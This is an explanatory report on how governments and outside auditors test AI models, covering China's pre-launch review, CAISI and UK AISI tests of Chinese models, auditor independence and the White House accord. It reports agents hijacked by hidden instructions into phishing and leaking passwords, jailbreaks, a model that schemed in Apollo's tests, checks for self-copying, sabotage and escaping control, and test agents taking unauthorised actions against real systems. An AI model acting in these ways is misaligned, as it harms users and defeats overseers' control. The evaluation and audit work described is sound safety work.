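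Foreign developers face a much higher barrier. Most foreign models, including those of OpenAI and Google, are officially unavailable in China, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. Apple began submitting parts of its AI system for review early in 2025, and the authorities paused the review that June. The CAC put Apple's services on its approved list on 15 July 2026. By then, the Chinese version used Alibaba's Qwen model, with some functions from Baidu. The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* reports that the delay gave Chinese phone makers a head start.

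Apple waited far longer than the usual two to five months, but that does not prove its system did badly on the tests. China and the United States were in a dispute over tariffs and technology exports at the time, and the CAC has not published its reasons. Foreign companies can complete the process, and Qian found Tesla among those in the registry.

### A filing or a licence?

The authorities present the process as a way to help the industry grow safely. The aims in Article 1 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (in the translation published by Digital Policy Alert) are to promote the "healthy development" of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost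 to companies.

Critics call the security assessment a licence. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) argues that a light registration turned into a state veto over which AI products people may use and what those products may say. Specialists on China disagree about whether the assessment works as a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Bit Wise, cites lawyers' observations that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

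The evidence on public chatbots supports Sheehan's account. Article 17 refers companies to the older rules for recommendation algorithms, which let them file up to ten working days after launch, but the CAC now reviews chatbots before launch and can make a company retrain its model repeatedly. A company that never satisfies the officials cannot launch, whether or not they call this a refusal, although one lawyer told Bit Wise that nobody really fails because a company can always adjust the model and try again. Zhang's description may be more accurate for an application built on a filed model.

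Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, says that China's review mixes safety, industrial strategy and political control. The standard supports at least the political part of that claim. Its "socialist core values" group includes terrorism and pornography, which many governments restrict, but also harm to "the national image". A developer can't avoid political trouble by making its model refuse all political questions, because the model has to answer ordinary questions about China's political system and history. If officials object to its answers, they can keep it off the market.

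## US government tests of Chinese models and the spread of national testing institutes

China's filing rules apply to services for the Chinese public, but developers publish the weights of many of the models behind those services. A foreign government can therefore download and test these models without asking permission. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, began publishing such tests in September 2025.

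### The first test of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, directed CAISI to evaluate China's most advanced models. CAISI started with three from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main results.

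| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best US model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to obey an attacker |
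| Jailbreaks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models |
| Censorship | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. Hijacked agents in CAISI's simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

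CAISI reprinted many of the scores that December. The capability gap varied widely by subject. On CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into vulnerable software, V3.1 scored 36.7% and Opus 4 66.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and Opus 4 90.2%.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) used the word "adversary" near the top. Lutnick also said DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested only one foreign company, so its results could not support a claim about foreign AI in general.

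### Eight months behind

CAISI has since tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (which makes GLM).

| Published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier |
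| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with a US model released six months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Well below the best US models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

To express a lag in months, CAISI first combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. It uses a method based on item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students. CAISI rates each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale, then calculates the chance that a model solves a task using Arena's formula, with the task in place of the rival model. V4 Pro got a rating of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI then plots the ratings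 against release dates and fits a line through each country's leading models. The American line is roughly eight months ahead.

By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was only about two months. CAISI (2026) attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. On one high school mathematics test in CAISI's suite, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a secret CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, which answers the charge that it picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The eight-month figure still depends on CAISI's decision to weight five subjects equally, and more weight on mathematics would probably have shortened the lag.

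The July report on GLM-5.2 was more favourable to the Chinese developer than the 2025 report. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, although CAISI's software, when searching for new attacks, succeeded sooner against it than against closed US models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

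CAISI tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They published results a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes also based Kimi K3's overall hacking rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

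Outside tests give some support to CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which does not compete with Z.ai, published its own test on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

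### How fair are the comparisons?

Critics of these evaluations object to the models CAISI chose for comparison, how it ran the Chinese models, and the political instructions it received.

In 2025 most of the American models were closed, meaning that customers could use them only through the developer's service. A company that wanted to run a model on its own machines could not choose GPT-5. Its American option in CAISI's list was gpt-oss, and in the table that CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking tests. CAISI's claim about the frontier was correct, since GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but a buyer of open models could reasonably have concluded that the Chinese model was better.

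CAISI explained its choice of comparison models better in 2026. To compare costs with V4 Pro, it excluded US models that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025 CAISI had listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses. The Kimi K3 test was less open. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers did not name the top US models, whose average score was 76.2% against Kimi K3's 32.2%. Readers therefore could not tell whether the public had access to those models.

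The second objection is that the American models may have had safeguards that the Chinese models lacked. CAISI reaches American models through their developers' online services, which may include filters that check questions and answers. It downloads the Chinese weights and runs them on its own servers, without any filters that DeepSeek or Z.ai add to their own services. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, noted this about the first evaluation. The gap between the 94% and 8% jailbreak figures may therefore come partly from filters on the American services.

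CAISI had good reason to test the bare model, since attackers and companies that build products on it can download the same thing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security. CAISI switched off the US developers' filters for the capability tests and left them on for the safeguard tests. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up, and used a prompt from Z.ai without which the mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10%. However, tests on CAISI's servers cannot show what a Chinese company does with the data of people who use its website.

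The political objection is harder to answer, because CAISI works under instructions that treat Chinese models as an adversary's, and its censorship test counts only the Chinese government's talking points. The test would not detect a model that repeated the US government's. The finding of censorship is still plausible, because Chinese rules require a model to uphold "socialist core values" before its launch. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, as one might expect if its developer was mainly trying to satisfy Chinese regulators.

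The best evidence that CAISI's results are not biased comes from other testers. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). These estimates are close to CAISI's July finding that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a US model four months older. CAISI's independence from the White House is still in doubt, and bias could also affect what it publishes. It has published full reports on Chinese models, while its agreements with American developers do not provide for publication.

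### Replies from China

Chinese commentators have responded more with other rankings and accusations about motive than with criticism of the tests. A Global Times editorial from 20 July 2026, republished as People's Daily Online's *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), celebrated Kimi K3 for reaching the top of Arena's ranking for front-end code within a day. The UK and US results appeared three days later. They do not conflict with the Arena ranking, because votes for the better web page don't measure how well a model attacks a network. The editorial shows that Chinese state media will cite an American leaderboard when a Chinese model leads it.

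The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, introduces a translation of the center's report and calls the proposal a product of confrontational thinking whose real aim is to suppress China. The deadline would be hard to meet. CAISI spent 22 days on GLM-5.2, and after a week of joint work on Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI described their results as preliminary.

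Chinese laboratories test American models too. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, included them in a 2025 study of dangerous capabilities. But Chinese testers have less access, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish few model weights between them and do not offer their services in China.

### What Washington does with the results

In November 2026 two House committees published a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy. They cited NIST's finding on GLM-5.3 as evidence that powerful hacking tools are now free to download, and added that anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The two chairmen want a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.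 A Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

In 2025 Lutnick cited DeepSeek's weakness as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, and a year later the committees reached much the same conclusion from GLM-5.3's strength. Both positions can be right, since a model can be worse than its American rivals and still help a criminal. But if good and bad scores lead to the same advice, the scores have little effect on it. The committees also warn that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, in which case good results on those evaluations could not clear a Chinese model for government use.

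Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is typical of American debate about China. Evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet officials and commentators keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks the reason is a fear of losing the race, which no lead would relieve, however many months long.

### The Huawei precedent

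The committees compare Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a 2012 warning from Congress. Replacing the equipment later required a $5 billion federal programme. Britain handled the same problem by having Huawei's products tested. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearance examined the products. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, and from 2014 a board led by the government's cybersecurity chief supervised its work.

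The centre found careless engineering. In one product its staff counted 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which made it hard to know whether Huawei had fixed a flaw everywhere. They also struggled to confirm that the source code they inspected was the code running in British networks. In its 2019 report, the board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

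These findings justified the limits the government placed on Huawei in January 2020, but American sanctions prompted the ban that followed in July. The January limits let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. In May the United States cut the company off from chips made with American technology, and the National Cyber Security Centre advised that it could no longer vouch for products built with substitute parts. In July the government banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027. Ministers were also under heavy pressure from Washington and their own MPs, and the test results gave them little reason to trust Huawei with untested chips.

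Testers of open-weight models have one advantage over the Banbury staff, because the file they download is the product itself. But they cannot read it like source code. They can only observe how the model behaves on the inputs they try, so a clean result would give weaker assurance about hidden behaviour than inspecting well-kept code.

### Joint tests between governments

Britain and the United States also cooperate through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST reports that it has published a list of key practices and open questions for its field.

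The network has published three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each of the ten member institutes did in these exercises. The researchers distinguish the power to decide what a test measures and how to score it from control over the computers, money and model access needed to run it. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

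Kenya is the network's only African member. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and checked test data in Kiswahili. They were credited as co-authors, but there is no record that they ran any model. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya might have been able to run models, but argue that contributing questions does not give a country control over an evaluation, including which models to test and whether to repeat the test after an update.

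They found the same pattern in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never became more than partly independent. Some relied on credits from the companies whose models they were testing, and those companies could withdraw the credits.

### Why test a model built elsewhere?

A country without a frontier developer cannot license or tax the companies that build the strongest models, but its citizens use those models and its criminals can use them too. According to the House committees, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A Korean institute that had tested such tools on typical Korean bank software could have told the banks which weaknesses to fix first.

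Local tests also cover what foreign testers overlook. A model that refuses to write a phishing message in English may write one in Swahili, and a test built in London may not include the mobile payment scams common in Nairobi. A government buying a model for its tax office needs to know how the model handles the country's language and laws.

Japan could test GLM-5.3 because Z.ai had published the weights, but testing a closed American model with its safeguards removed requires the developer's consent. Governments therefore find it easier to publish the faults of Chinese open models than those of American closed ones. That could change if China restricts AI exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list and required companies to register such exports in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules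 and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The effect on open weights is unclear, partly because the draft does not specify what counts as exporting a model.

An institute also needs computing power and a secure place to work. In ten test runs, UK AISI, one of the best-equipped institutes, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. A poorer institute would be less protected against the same danger if it tested those agents.

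Having an institute does not give a government power over a developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) catalogued the rules of 19 countries and the EU on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. None of the twenty hosted a frontier developer by the paper's definition. Sixteen had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

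### Do the testers set the world's rules?

When Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results, he said that "setting the standards" would help secure American leadership. There is some reason to think that whoever writes the tests sets the world's rules, since test designers decide what counts as harm and developers tend to improve whatever the tests measure. CAISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, test software that UK AISI developed and gave away. An institute that uses Inspect saves months of work and may also adopt British choices about how to run and score a test.

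Trade law treats the testing of products separately from the rules they must meet. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members are to accept each other's test results whenever possible, even if their procedures differ, but the importing country decides whether the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Members are also to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country that wants its testing methods to spread has reason to take them to bodies such as ISO. The agreement covers goods, so it probably doesn't apply to a model that customers use over the internet, which looks more like a service.

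Countries can go further and sign mutual recognition agreements. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, an approved American laboratory can test telecoms equipment for sale in Europe, but it must test against European requirements, so it gains business without any say over the rules. Even that was hard to arrange, and the parts of the agreement on electrical safety and medical devices never came fully into operation. Article 39 of the EU AI Act similarly allows a testing body outside the EU to assess high-risk systems if its country has an agreement with the EU.

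The size of a market may therefore matter more than who writes its tests, since a developer that wants European customers has to meet European requirements. Whether developers then apply those requirements everywhere is disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a company can sell the same model worldwide and change only the paperwork, which costs little. The opposing argument is that the EU's Code of Practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making separate versions for each market would cost more than following the Code everywhere. This second argument applies only to developers that sign the Code, and Meta has not signed it.

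National institutes are further from setting rules than either argument suggests. A recognition agreement helps a company only if both countries require a test before sale. The EU requires one for high-risk systems and China requires one for public chatbots, but they test for different things. A European laboratory's finding that a chatbot is accurate would not show Chinese officials whether the chatbot harms "the national image".

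## Outside auditors: who tests the developers and who pays

Private groups were testing unreleased models before any government had an institute to do this, but only because developers gave them access. Since September 2026, six large American companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and Illinois has passed a law that will require some developers to do so. In most of these arrangements, the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator.

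### Testing by invitation

A small team at the Alignment Research Center, a California nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023. The team checked whether the models could copy themselves to new computers and obtain the money to keep running. It concluded that GPT-4 could not, but it had tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI sold, and OpenAI had not given it the ability to train the model further. The team later became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

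Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether AI models deceive the people using them. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed too often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic reported that further training had largely removed the problem, and released a later version. Apollo could not have stopped the launch if Anthropic had disagreed.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's own results, add independent methods and supply missing expertise "where appropriate", which the developer decides. OpenAI's safety framework promises outside tests of safeguards only if the company decides that a release warrants them and good testers are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 25% on having outsiders repeat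 the company's evaluations, because OpenAI had promised only to "work with" them.

METR's test of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 shows the terms in practice.

- **Access:** METR could use the model and read its reasoning, the text it writes to itself before answering. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model.
- **Time:** METR had several weeks before the launch.
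- **Payment:** METR took no fee. Its policy was to refuse payment from developers for evaluations, though it accepted free use of their models.
- **Publication:** METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

METR estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and seventeen minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, escaping human control or sabotaging its developer. That conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's checklist answers, which METR could not verify. OpenAI's right of approval is another weakness, because readers cannot tell whether it changed anything.

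Other evaluators have had worse terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of developers withholding details of their models and demanding results in very little time. An evaluator with a few days can run its standard tests but has no time to investigate an unexpected result.

### The first independence standard

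In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, now a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its rules on conflicts of interest are the most contested. Bak-Coleman (2026) objected to nearly all of them in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The table lists the rules alongside the objections. It takes the rule on shares from the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

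| Possible conflict | Rule in AEF-1 | Bak-Coleman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the tested company | Anyone who holds shares directly, or has an immediate family member who does, stays out of the evaluation | The rules are too soft on family, friends and colleagues |
| Jobs with the company | A check on employment | It misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
| Ownership by a competitor | The evaluator must disclose it | A competitor could still control the evaluator |
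| Donors | No duty to reveal their stakes in AI companies | A donor could have money riding on the result |
| Future access | No effective safeguard | A developer can decline to invite a critical evaluator back |

The Forum could easily close some of these gaps by adding a waiting period for people who recently worked for the developer and requiring donors to declare their investments. Evaluators' dependence on developers for future access is much harder to fix, because no rule for evaluators can make a developer invite them again. This dependence also affects evaluators who take no fee. METR needed OpenAI's consent to test GPT-5 before its launch, and it would need consent again for the next model.

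The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, called for stricter separation. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. The evaluator should have final control over its report. The letter also calls for each developer to admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This would help because a developer could not easily dismiss a finding that three evaluators had reached separately.

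Bak-Coleman has a broader complaint about who belongs to the Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces much of the members' money to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk, and points to staff who moved between developers, funders and evaluators. One member's chief executive used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties could bias evaluators in different directions, since someone hoping to return to OpenAI might go easy on it, while a charity that fears human extinction might reward alarming results. Kalkar and colleagues share part of the worry, citing researchers who think evaluators and developers' staff know one another too well and hold similar ideas about which risks matter, so that both may overlook the same problems.

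### Auditing the company as well as the model

A model can pass every test and still be dangerous if its developer stores it carelessly or ignores the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors examine the whole company. The auditors would check whether its safety and security claims are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as chatbot addiction.

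Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. AAL-3 goes further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced.

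The proposal cites METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report as an early example of AAL-1. The report assessed whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. In such a review, the outsider checks the company's argument instead of only testing its model.

At higher levels, auditors would interview staff and examine model internals, training records, computing use and minutes of decisions. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few auditors would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. Each conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for example after an important update.

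Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when they move to or from a developer. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company but do not choose one. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, organizations that might expect to do the audits. Their experience is useful, but they also have an interest in demand for audits.

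### Promises to let the auditors in

Developers moved closer to this arrangement in September 2026, after their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators in the company with access much like an employee's, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea.

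The value of an embedded assessment depends on the contract between the developer and the evaluator. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the contract cover access, security, independence and legal protection. If it doesn't clearly guarantee access, the developer could cut it off while the evaluator is following up a worrying result. They also warn that a developer with too much control over the evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment.

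On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would set up an evaluation practice with it. Accenture had agreed in 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and sell services built on it. In a letter published the same day as the announcement, the Forum said evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business", and the 2025 agreement looks like an example. A separate practice might reduce the conflict of interest, depending on who owns it and where its staff expect to work next.

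In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators, who need their help to know where to look.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. The accord creates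 no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The text had no deadlines, so on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
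| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates can be used to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. Each auditor can also start work a month before the company must have the standards for its controls. The board committee might meet before the auditor has anything to report, and the statement quoted by CNA (2026) says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting by then.

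The accord also leaves the companies to define what a good control is and what makes an auditor independent. It has no requirement to publish the findings and no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns because plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development. The EU's Code of Practice does require its signatories to use qualified, independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with exceptions.

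### What a softened finding is worth

The accord does not rule out developer pays, an arrangement in which the tested company funds its own evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $0.5 million from auditing Tern, the invented hiring model, and expects $2 million from later contracts if the developer keeps it on. If the evaluator then finds a serious flaw, reporting it could put those contracts at risk.

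If it reports the flaw plainly, it has a 40% chance of keeping the client. If it calls the flaw minor, the chance rises to 90%, but there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out and costs the evaluator $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. In millions of dollars, its expected profits are

$$\text{plain report: } 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.3$$

$$\text{softened report: } 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 5 = 1.8$$

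The evaluator gains half a million dollars on average by softening the finding, even though nobody offered it a bribe. Softening pays whenever the extra chance of keeping the client, multiplied by the value of the later work, exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by its cost. In this example, the gain is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ million dollars and the loss is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ million. The result depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and who checks its work.

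| Arrangement | Plain report | Softened report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Developers pay into a common fund, but each still chooses its evaluator | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| The fund picks at random from five evaluators, so each has a 20% chance of the later work | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A public agency pays and has an 80% chance of renewing the contract whatever the finding | 2.1 | 1.6 |
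| The developer chooses and pays, but spot checks raise the chance of exposure to 30% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Pooling the fees does nothing by itself, because the evaluator still needs the developer to choose it again. Random assignment removes the evaluator's motive to please the developer. Public funding does too, as long as the funding agency doesn't care about the result. If the agency wanted a national champion to launch on time, or a rival to fail, the evaluator would have a similar motive to please the agency. Spot checks work even if the developer still chooses the evaluator, but only if someone else can repeat the evaluation well enough to find flaws.

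There is experimental evidence for changes of this kind, though it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. At a random group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool and rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their emissions. The researchers made all three changes together, so the main result does not show how much each contributed. Rechecking a pollution reading is also easier than repeating a month of work inside an AI company.

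An evaluator may also soften its findings without noticing, rather than deliberately as in the example. It might describe a result as "limited" instead of "worrying", or decide that an odd answer is not worth another week of work. Random assignment does not remove every motive for this, because an individual tester may hope for a job at the developer whichever organisation holds the contract.

### Licensed verifiers

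Some legislators want the state to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies of experts that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. The idea resembles a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Under that proposal, governments would set the goals and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy the services of one of them.

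Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Starts a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit from 2028 |
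| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate IVOs, but does not require developers to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have CAISI license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year |
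| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would require very large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months |

So far only Illinois requires audits, and its law names no body to approve the auditors. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies. If a developer may choose and pay its auditor, "financially independent" will need a definition, since the audit fee is itself a financial tie. California has a way to approve verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire one. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the governor asked a group of experts to advise whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to embed evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an assembly member who worked on the auditor laws, has pointed out that evaluators'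 contracts with developers can create a conflict of interest.

The case for IVOs is mostly about speed and expertise. A private firm can pay more than a government agency, hire quickly, and change its tests without waiting for new legislation. Brundage and colleagues add that with private auditors, the public does not have to rely entirely on government for technical skill. The small staffs and budgets of the EU and US testing offices support that argument. If IVOs compete for customers, they also have a reason to find cheaper and better methods.

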